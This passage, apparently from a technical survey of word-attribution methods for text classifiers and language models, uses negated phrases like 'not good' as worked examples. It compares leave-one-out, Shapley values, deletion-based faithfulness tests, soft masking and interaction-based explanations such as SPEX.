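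Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are closer to a global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. The +1.6 for "good" summarises the word's effect across many possible sentences, most of which the user did not write.

### Whether "favorite" should be positive

Murdoch and colleagues say a method fails if it scores "favorite" as negative or neutral in "used to be my favorite", but whether they are right depends on what the score is for.

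A positive score for "favorite" helps a reader understand how the model reached its prediction. If "my favorite" scores positive, "used to be" scores negative and the whole phrase scores negative, then the model has detected the praise, but "used to be" has outweighed it. If "favorite" scores negative, the reader can't distinguish this model from one that has wrongly learned to treat "favorite" as a criticism. The negative score is also a bad guide to other reviews, where "favorite" may be praise. Murdoch and colleagues add that earlier methods mix the sentiment of the whole document into each word's score in complex and unspecified ways.

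However, the highlight is supposed to explain a particular output, and in this sentence "favorite" may well make the output more negative. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so leave-one-out correctly gives the word a negative score. Similarly, "used to be my" is hardly a complaint without "favorite". Someone who saw "favorite" highlighted in green and deleted it to make the review harsher would probably make it less harsh.

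A neutral score is harder to defend because, like the Shapley value of 0 for "good" in "not good", it would hide both the word's own sentiment and its effect in the sentence.

The treebank can't settle this disagreement. Its raters saw phrases out of context, so comparing a method's scores with their labels only tests whether the scores reflect what a phrase conveys by itself. A method that perfectly measured the effect of deleting "favorite" would do badly on this test. The finding that Integrated Gradients gave most positive passages a negative score has the same limitation, since these passages came from negative reviews and the method wasn't meant to recover their sentiment in isolation.

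A reader can get both answers if the display also shows the interaction. For "not good", adding the pair's −4 to the +2 for "good" gives the effect of "good" in the sentence, −2. A positive score for "favorite" is therefore useful as long as the score for the whole phrase appears beside it, but it would be misleading in an ordinary highlight with one colour per word.

### Scores arranged in a tree

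Hierarchical explanations show phrase scores at several levels, from single words to the whole text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, a method that builds the hierarchy from the top down. HEDGE cuts the text where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, then cuts the pieces in the same way until only single words remain. To score a piece, it masks everything else and takes the model's output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class. A word's score is therefore based on its effect in isolation, and the reader sees the negation at the level where the words join.

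In one positive review, BERT's tree grouped "not a bad" as a positive phrase. An LSTM classified the same review as negative, and its tree showed no interaction between "not" and "bad". The two models differed in the same way on a review containing "never fails". Here the trees help explain why one model was right and the other wrong, which highlighting only "bad" could not do.

These are selected examples, but the HEDGE paper also reports a broader test. It scattered the words of each review's highest-scoring phrase at random through the text and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On treebank sentences the average fall was 0.124 for BERT, 0.020 for the LSTM and 0.016 for a convolutional network. BERT therefore seems to depend much more on words staying together, although part of its fall may be a reaction to scrambled text.

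HEDGE can only group neighbouring words, so it can't group "not" with "entertaining" in "not heartwarming or entertaining" without including the words between them. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, argue that this restriction suits transformers badly, because attention links distant words as directly as adjacent ones. Their method repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are in the text. It measures interaction by how much each group's score changes when the other is removed. With leave-one-out scores, removing "not" changes the score of "good" from −2 to +2, and removing "good" changes the score of "not" from −4 to 0, so the pair's interaction is 4 + 4 = 8. The method ignores the direction of these changes, so two words that strengthened each other by the same amounts would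 also have an interaction of 8.

In a test on treebank sentences, masking the top 20 per cent of words lowered BERT's probability for the predicted class by 60.6 percentage points with this method and 46.7 with HEDGE. A version of the method that could merge only neighbouring words did consistently worse, which suggests that grouping distant words helps. But the test only checks whether the selected words matter together, so a method could pass it while grouping "not" with the wrong word.

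### When the model disagrees with the labels

The main limit of all the treebank comparisons is that the labels describe human sentiment, not the model's computation. The labels would be the same for a model that ignored negation. An explanation's agreement with them is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model interprets phrases as people do.

Jin and colleagues provide a clear example, though they use it for a different purpose. They trained an LSTM on the usual reviews together with single words whose labels they had reversed. It classified reviews as accurately as before but learned the wrong sentiment for isolated words. Scoring phrases by the model's output for the phrase alone now gave a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55. Jin and colleagues conclude that such scores can mislead, which is true for someone who wants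 to know how words work in ordinary reviews. But the scores were an accurate measure of how this model treated isolated words, and that accuracy lowered their correlation with the human ratings.

This can happen even when the labels are unaltered. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, trained several small networks on the treebank, including its labelled phrases, and then put "not" in front of positive and negative adjectives. A network with a single self-attention layer handled the positive adjectives fairly well, since "not" lowered their scores, but "not" also made the scores of the negative adjectives even more negative. A convolutional network and a one-layer transformer showed the same pattern.

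Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the networks combine words. The self-attention network roughly adds up the tokens' scores, and "not" acquires a negative score because it occurs 2,086 times in negative training examples and only 813 times in positive ones. If "not" scores −1, "good" +1 and "bad" −2, then "not good" scores 0 and "not bad" −3. In another test, on 65 phrases that begin with "not", "never" or "hardly", removing the negation raised this network's score every time, even though 17 of the phrases were positive. A network that multiplies the vectors of neighbouring words did better on negated negative adjectives.

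Negative scores for "not" and "not bad" are both faithful explanations of the self-attention network. People rate phrases like "not bad" as positive in the treebank, so a comparison with its labels would count the second score as an error of the explanation method, even though the network made the error. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the self-attention network got 80.3 per cent of test sentences right and the multiplying network 81.3 per cent.

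A positive score can be just as ambiguous. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, describe a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that labelled "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and their own method both attributed this label mostly to "worth". An LSTM that handles the negation correctly might also give "worth" a positive score under contextual decomposition, but as a step towards a negative prediction.

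Cai and colleagues found the cause by looking at similar texts. "The fries were worth coming back" was also labelled positive, so the negation had made no difference to the label. Their method also found that "not", which didn't occur in the original sentence, pushed the label towards negative. They conclude that the forest can handle negation but misses the short form "n't". Their evidence doesn't establish that the forest can handle negation, because a classifier could treat "not" as a negative word without ever reversing the sentiment of the words it negates, like the small networks that Sun and colleagues studied.

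### Negative prefixes

The same ambiguity arises inside words such as "uninteresting", where the negation is a prefix that a tokenizer may or may not separate from the rest. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) applied Integrated Gradients to Flan-T5-xxl, a language model with about 11 billion parameters, as it classified the sentiment of single words. In the examples they selected, negative prefixes that turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word had high scores in the heatmaps. They interpret this as the prefix flipping the sentiment.

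They found no clear pattern in the heatmaps when the model's task was instead to decide whether a word contains a negation. Yet after seeing two worked examples, the model recognised about 86 per cent of the words with a negative prefix or suffix. It must have used some information to do this, so the lack of a pattern is more likely a failure of the heatmaps than of the model.

The sentiment heatmaps do not show whether the prefix reverses the root. The prefix would also score highly in "uninteresting" if the model simply treated "un" as a negative token. There is some reason to suspect this, because Flan-T5 too often classified neutral words with negative affixes as negative. Signed scores for "unselfish", where the prefix negates a criticism, would help decide between the two explanations. In that word, "un" should score positive if the model reverses the root and negative if the model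 has only learned a negative cue.

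## Deletion tests on trained language models

Deletion tests check word scores against the model itself and need no human labels. The experimenter removes the words that a method scored highest, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing these words should change the output more than removing other words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

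The usual versions of this test come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the top-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the "not good" example, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.88. Removing "not" lowers this to 0.12, and keeping only "not" gives 0.5. Any method that ranks "not" first therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.76 and a sufficiency of 0.38 for its top word. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and LIME all rank "not" first, so they tie on this test even though they differ on whether "good" matters.

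A deletion curve repeats the measurement while r grows. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results:

(1 / (B + 1)) × Σ ( p(x) − p(x without rₖ) )

where B is the number of steps, here 5, and k runs from 0 (nothing removed) to B. On the benchmark's film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.058 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues offered these measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

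Deletion tests are still common. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies them to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models by replacing the embeddings of the top-scored tokens with zeros, and then doing the same to all the other tokens.

### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a review calls a film "brilliant" and "moving", and either word is enough to convince the classifier:

- f(nothing) = 0
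- f(brilliant) = +2
- f(moving) = +2
- f(both) = +2

Leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 because the output stays at +2 when either word is deleted alone. The Shapley value gives each word +1, the average of its contribution when it is added first (+2) and when it is added second (0). A deletion test shows that the words matter only if it deletes both, which lowers the output to 0 and the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.5.

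As with "not good", leave-one-out correctly describes the effect of deleting each word alone, and the Shapley value correctly describes the effect of deleting both. In a long review, leave-one-out could rank both words below a word with a tiny effect, and a deletion curve based on that ranking might take many steps to remove them both. The leave-one-out scores would then have low comprehensiveness, even though they correctly describe the effect of deleting one word.

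### What "not" acts on

DeYoung and colleagues point out that their averaged measures score an ordering of the tokens. A method can score well by ranking "not" near the top, regardless of what the word does in the sentence.

If "dull" contributes −2 and "funny" contributes +2, a classifier that correctly reverses "funny" gives the review "dull, not funny" a score of −4. A classifier that wrongly applies "not" to "dull" gives it +4. Deleting "not" brings both scores to 0, so the probability of each classifier's predicted class falls from 0.98 to 0.5. A method that ranks "not" first therefore has the same comprehensiveness, 0.48, for both classifiers, even though only one handles the negation correctly.

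Removing a second word can make the test misleading. In the correct classifier, "not" interacts with "funny", while "dull" acts alone. Deleting "not" and "funny" leaves "dull", which is still clearly negative, so comprehensiveness is only 0.10. Deleting "not" and "dull" instead leaves "funny" and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.86. The method that pairs "not" with the wrong word scores much higher because "dull" and "not funny" are separate criticisms, and either is enough for a negative verdict.

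Some versions of the test also discard evidence of interactions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains the reasoning of models that process images and text, ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores. It then replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so the curve can never rise. In the earlier example of "never fails to impress", deleting "never" makes the prediction negative, and then deleting "fails" makes it positive again. This recovery is good evidence that the two words interact, but the adjusted curve doesn't show it.

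### Whether shortened texts are a fair test

Masked text may be unlike anything in a model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to both methods that mask words to compute importance scores and tests that mask words to check those scores.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to improve both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by altering a model's confidence on shortened texts, while keeping its original predictions and their explanations the same. A good score can therefore come from how a model responds to shortened texts, without any improvement in the explanation.

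The method of removal also affects the result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top-scored 20 per cent of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights and gradients as scores. For a Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens chosen by attention beat random ones 86 per cent of the time under deletion but only 43 per cent under replacement. On long film reviews, the pattern reversed for the same model, with 71 per cent under deletion and 92 per cent under replacement.

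In the deletion tests, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than randomly chosen tokens. Several were just below 50 per cent, but others were far below. Of the 18, 14 used gradients. Without a random baseline, a method could appear faithful just because removing most of a text nearly always damages the output.

One remedy is to train the model on masked texts, as Madsen and colleagues do. Basu and Chakraborty object that anyone checking a deployed model needs to know about that model, not a retrained version. Their objection seems right for an audit of an existing system, but the fragments left by deletion are still unnatural.

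The objection that deletion produces unnatural text is weaker than usual for negation, because deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, "The film was good". The objection applies much more strongly to the sufficiency test, which would keep only "not". Deleting one word at a time is also less likely to produce nonsense than deleting half of a review.

### Soft masking

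Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, respond to the objection by removing only parts of words. Their method sets a random selection of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If a token has a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, each number survives with probability 0.8 in the sufficiency test and 0.2 in the comprehensiveness test. The measures are

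Soft-NC = d(important parts removed) / d(everything removed)

Soft-NS = 1 − d(important parts kept) / d(everything removed)

where d is the fall in the probability of the predicted class, or zero if that probability rises. NC and NS stand for normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both.

Unlike the ordinary tests, these use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by counting how often a real method's scores beat random scores for the same text. Across four datasets and five scoring methods, the proportion was 0.529 for Soft-NC and 0.394 for ordinary normalised comprehensiveness. It was 0.462 for Soft-NS and 0.349 for ordinary normalised sufficiency. Soft masking did better, but even its best result was weak, since choosing at random would give about 0.5. Ties count as failures, so a figure below 0.5 need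 not mean that random scores won more often.

It is also unclear why a half-erased embedding would be more natural than a missing word, because no real text produces a vector for "not" with a random half of its numbers set to zero.

Zhao and Shan (*ReAGent*, 2024) adapted the measures to models that generate text. The probability of a single next token was too sensitive, so they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after masking. Their scoring method replaces a random 30 per cent of the prompt with words proposed by RoBERTa and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the original next token becomes less likely. It repeats this until the model can still predict that token after the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of the prompt is replaced. The replacements read more naturally than gaps, but each round raises the scores of all replaced tokens equally, whether the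 drop in probability came from one of them or from several together.

### Matching the number of words kept

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in soft masking. If scores serve as probabilities of keeping words, a method with higher average scores keeps more words and can do better for that reason alone. The expected number of words kept is simply the sum of the scores. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews:

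| Scoring method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention and discards negative contributions. Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method, because they kept about 80 words. The pattern is much less clear for Soft-NC, where random scores did no better than Integrated Gradients.

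The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens, sᵢ is the score of token i, and π is the share of tokens to keep. With α = 2, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, and their mean falls from 0.5 to 0.34. π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC are the old measures applied to the adjusted scores. Huang and Chan calculate them for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They measure the change in the output with the Hellinger distance between the old and new probabilities of the next token:

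H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

In their formula, each random draw keeps or zeroes a whole token, so the masking is soft only on average. They acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

They also distinguish two ways of running the model on the altered text. With recomputed attention, the remaining words can receive different attention weights. With fixed attention, the model reuses the weights from the original text, so the test mainly measures the loss of the masked word's information. If "not" worked partly by changing how much attention other words receive, fixed attention would miss that part of its effect. Recomputed attention is closer to what happens when a user deletes a word.

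With recomputed attention, Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC over five datasets on both Llama and Mistral. It averaged 0.92 on Llama and 0.52 on Mistral, compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. The larger lead, on Llama, is due to BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 on Llama, while attention and Value Zeroing each averaged 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, which gives it an advantage.

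No method clearly led on π-Soft-NS, although random scores now came last on average for both models, as they should. With fixed attention, no method clearly led on π-Soft-NC either. Ordinary deletion ranked the methods differently again, with Value Zeroing first on Llama and attention first on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

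Matching the number of words doesn't make the test sensitive to interactions. When the absolute scores for "not good" are scaled so that the largest is 1, the Shapley value gives "not" 1 and "good" 0, while leave-one-out gives them 1 and 0.5. In the uncorrected comprehensiveness test, the Shapley scores always remove "not" and keep "good", which moves the log odds from −2 to +2. The leave-one-out scores also remove "good" half the time, so the average output is only +1. The Shapley scores therefore do better on the test, even though they give zero to "good", a word whose removal moves the output by 2. If π is 0.5, the correction pushes the leave-one-out score for "good" towards zero as well, and the two methods tie.

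### Second-order scores for generated text

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first-order methods such as gradients miss nonlinear effects in models that generate text. Their score for token i is

Mᵢ × ( β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ )

Mᵢ is the share of attention-weighted information that flows from the token to the position of the next word. Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. Iᵢ measures how much the next-word probabilities change when the token alone is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

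Second derivatives can capture interactions between words, as Integrated Hessians showed, but only if they are taken with respect to two different words. HETA uses only the second derivatives within each token's own embedding. In the function 2g − 4ng for "not good", these are zero for both words, and HETA ignores the mixed derivative of −4, which contains the whole interaction. Real embeddings have some curvature, but it still doesn't measure what "not" does to "good". HETA's final scores are also never negative, so they can't show the direction of a word's effect. For "brilliant" and "moving", masking either word alone changes nothing, and HETA would score both at zero in this simple model.

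Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA on the uncorrected soft measures. On a task that requires the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to connect distant words, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and the next best method scored 2.05. Since the test did not match the number of words kept or removed, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from better word scores.

Their other test uses 2,000 texts, each combining a story passage, a science passage and a question about the science. Scores should be concentrated on the science passage, where two GPT models had marked the evidence. The measure is the total score on the important science tokens minus the total on the important story tokens, after scaling all scores to sum to one. HETA did best on all four models, with values between 4.25 and 5.10. Under the stated definition, a method whose scores are never negative can't exceed 1, so the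 published figures must involve some further scaling. The test shows whether a method ignores a distracting passage, which it can do without representing how the words in the science passage combine.

For generated text, Shilpika and colleagues average over replacements for a token instead of deleting it. This avoids unnatural gaps, but it still varies one token at a time, so two redundant words could both score near zero. They tried the method on seven prompts and eight models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. Guided by the scores, they replaced the heading "Passage" in one prompt with "Sentence", and the model's answer became more coherent. This is useful evidence that the scores can locate a troublesome token, but the study is too small to show how often they do.

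### Tracing influence through generated sentences

Most of these methods relate each generated word directly to the prompt, but a model that works through a problem in several steps also uses its own earlier sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) therefore proposes CAGE, which follows influence through the generated text.

CAGE takes scores from any existing method, sets negative ones to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to one. Suppose an answer draws 10 per cent of its influence from prompt sentence A, 30 per cent from prompt sentence B and 60 per cent from an intermediate step. If that step drew 80 per cent from A and 20 per cent from B, the total for A is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and the total for B is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. Direct scores alone would have made B look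 three times as important as A. For a whole text, with the direct influences in a matrix A and the identity matrix I, the totals are

Y = A (I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and on a task of listing facts from a prompt. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how fast the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered five scoring methods, two models, two datasets and two versions of the measure, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems. The comparisons share models and texts, so they are not independent, and some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, but the consistency is still good evidence that intermediate sentences carry influence that direct scores miss.

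CAGE's deletion results are not evidence about negation, because deleting a whole sentence removes "not" together with the word it modifies. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which discards the information needed to represent a reversal. Two negative links in a row should produce a positive effect, as in "never fails", but CAGE removes both links. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can be informative, but drop them because they make the totals unstable.

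### Negated phrases in the test data

None of the measures in this section isolates an interaction, although the model outputs used to compute them are sometimes enough to calculate one. For the text "not good", comprehensiveness for "not" uses the output for "good" alone, and sufficiency uses the output for "not" alone. Calculating the interaction of −4 requires these two outputs and those for the full and empty texts. The published measures average such outputs over many steps and texts, and the interaction can't be recovered from the average.

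Huang and Chan included SST2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and note that many of its sentences contain negation and irony, but they don't report results for the negated sentences separately. On SST2 as a whole, random scores had the highest π-Soft-NC of all nine sets of scores on one model and the second highest on the other. Negation may contribute to this, but so may short sentences or the masking itself, and the overall figures don't separate these causes.

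Their evidence on a phrase of this kind is a single example, a negative film review containing "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase among its top 10 per cent of tokens, while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or words near it. Highlighting the whole phrase may help a reader understand the model's classification. But, like the heatmaps of negative prefixes, it doesn't show whether the model reversed "positive" or only treated "little" as a negative word.

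## Predicting a model's output under many maskings

A deletion curve tests only a few maskings of a text, and the explanation's own ranking determines which ones. A stricter test masks words at random and compares each output with the one that the explanation predicts. For word scores, the prediction is a constant plus the scores of the visible words. The usual measure is R², which was 0.5 for the best additive fit to "not good":

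R² = 1 − Σ ( f(S) − h(S) )² / Σ ( f(S) − f̄ )²

where h(S) is the predicted output, f̄ is the average output, and both sums run over the tested maskings. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and predicting the average every time has an R² of 0. Anything worse is negative. For example, the Shapley values for "never fails to impress" were +2/3 for each word, so they predict +1.33 for "fails to impress", where the output is −2. Over all eight maskings, their R² is −0.67.

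*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to compare word scores with explanations that include interactions. In one example, the classifier rates "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" makes the rating negative. Single-word methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. These scores predict the effect of masking either word alone fairly well, but their sum predicts an even larger fall for masking both. In the invented version of this phrase, masking both words leaves the output at +2.

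### A coefficient for every group of words

SPEX represents the value function as a sum with one term for every set of words T, which is called its Fourier form:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The exponent is the number of words in T that are visible, so a term equals F(T) when that number is even and −F(T) when it is odd. For a text of d words, the coefficients are

F(T) = (1 / 2^d) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

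where the sum runs over all maskings. "Not good" has four outputs: 0 for nothing, +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for both. Its coefficients are

- constant: (0 + 2 + 0 − 2) / 4 = 0
- "not": (0 + 2 − 0 + 2) / 4 = 1
- "good": (0 − 2 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0
- "not" and "good" together: (0 − 2 − 0 − 2) / 4 = −1

The coefficient for "not" is positive even though the word lowers the output, because the coefficient is multiplied by −1 when the word is visible. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value.

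The variance of the outputs is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here it is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the additive fit missed the half that comes from the pair.

"Never fails to impress" has only two nonzero coefficients, +1 for "never" and "fails" together and −1 for all three words, so all of its variance comes from interactions.

### Decoding the important interactions

A 20-word sentence already has over a million coefficients. SPEX relies on sparsity, the observation that only a small number of them are large in practice. It finds these as follows:

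1. It runs the model on 256 related maskings and transforms the outputs into 256 sums of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats this after switching a chosen group of words, so that visible words become masked and masked words become visible. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
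3. It works out from the pattern of sign changes which words the coefficient belongs to. Switching "not" changes the signs of the coefficients for "not" and for the pair, while switching "good" changes only the pair's.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remaining sums again.

The smaller coefficients in each sum act as noise and can flip some of the signs. Kang and colleagues therefore take the groups of switched words from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that lets a receiver recover a message even if some of its bits arrive wrong. In the experiments, recovery is guaranteed if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

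A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and earlier methods have to consider each one. SPEX doesn't list the possible interactions. It needs about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of this length, which is still a lot of computation for one explanation. For texts of 14 words or fewer, running every possible masking would take less computation than using SPEX with these settings.

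### How much single-word scores miss

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks:

- **Sentiment**: 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, which a DistilBERT model classified. The output score was the model's raw score for "positive".
- **DROP**: 100 passages with questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The researchers masked words.
- **HotpotQA**: 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers masked whole sentences.

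A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions in the last two tasks, and the output score measured how probable its original answer remained. Each R² is an average over texts, with 10,000 random maskings per text. The column for words and pairs shows the best fit that scores every unit and every pair of units, and a dash marks texts that were too long for this fit.

| Task and length | LIME | SHAP | Banzhaf | Words and pairs | SPEX |
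|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.62 | −6.77 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | −5.29 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

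Even Banzhaf values, which suit these maskings best, leave about a sixth of the variance in the model's output unexplained for the shortest film reviews and about a third for those of 32 to 63 words. On the question-answering tasks, they leave roughly half or more unexplained. Single-word scores therefore describe the sentiment classifier much better than they describe the question-answering model.

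Adding pairs of words recovers most of what single words miss in short reviews, which suggests that larger groups matter less there. On longer HotpotQA texts, pairs do slightly better than SPEX. On long DROP passages, SPEX is only a little better than the Banzhaf values, and about half the variance remains unexplained. The perfect result for the shortest reviews is unsurprising, since SPEX could run nearly every masking of them.

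Shapley values aren't designed to predict the outputs of random maskings, as Kang and colleagues point out. The negative results for SHAP therefore don't mean that the software calculated the values badly.

### Choosing words to remove together

Kang and colleagues also used each explanation to choose r words whose removal should change the output most. An explanation with interactions lets them choose the words as a group. For "never fails to impress", they would remove "never" or "fails" if r = 1, but not both if r = 2, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. Equal Shapley values can't distinguish this pair from the other pairs. On texts with 32 to 63 units, SPEX did better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA and about as well as the pair methods on sentiment. On longer texts, it did better than the single-word methods.

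For HotpotQA, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. The researchers took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of their sentences people had marked. SPEX had the highest share however many maskings the methods used. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement with people is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the model could have used other sentences.

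In a case study that provides a more direct check, the researchers altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and added that pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched yet. A small Llama model correctly judged that the reader should not pull the lever only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching and found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though it gives a reason not to pull the lever.

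### Fewer runs of the model

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the same R² with about a tenth as many runs. Besides sparsity, they rely on the pattern that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same words. To measure this, they took each group of words with one of the largest coefficients, left out one word at a time, and counted how often the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80 per cent of the time for both sentiment classification and image captioning.

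ProxySPEX runs the model on random maskings and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one word at a time and then model further effects within each branch. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which is fast because it doesn't require running the language model again.

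Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with an additive fit while increasing the number of maskings. The additive fit soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is good evidence that the additive fit's errors come from its form, since more data didn't remove them.

Phrases with two reversals may be difficult for this method. In the invented version of "never fails to impress", no word has a coefficient of its own, so no first split improves the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees do worse when large interactions lack smaller ones beneath them. A real classifier probably gives "impress" some weight by itself, which would make the phrase easier.

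Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, a paper from May 2026, correct for the errors of the trees. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that the interaction scores of a sum are the sum of the interaction scores:

score(f) = score(trees) + score(f − trees)

ProxySHAP calculates the trees' score exactly, then corrects it with an estimate of the remainder's score from the same maskings. This correction can be noisy enough to make the result worse. For interactions of up to k words in a text of d words, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to d^(k−1) divided by the number of maskings. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of maskings is far larger than d^(k−1).

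In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and other methods, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP because it uses trees, but its errors were also lower for other kinds of model, including language models.

These errors measure how far estimated interaction scores are from the true ones, while R² measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output. Estimates of −2 for "not" and 0 for "good" match the Shapley values exactly but still miss half of the variance in the output. ProxySHAP estimates interaction scores more accurately and with less computation, but it doesn't show how many interactions an explanation should include.

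### When simple scores are enough

The additive fit to short film reviews had an R² of 0.84, well above the 0.5 for "not good", presumably because most words in a review aren't part of a reversal like that.

But a high R² for a text doesn't guarantee that the scores for a negated phrase in it are right. Suppose a review contains "not good" and eight other words that each raise or lower the output by 2, independently of all other words. Each of the eight words contributes 1 to the variance of the output, as do "not" and the interaction between "not" and "good". Single-word scores miss only the interaction, so their R² is 0.9, even though the score for "good" is 0.

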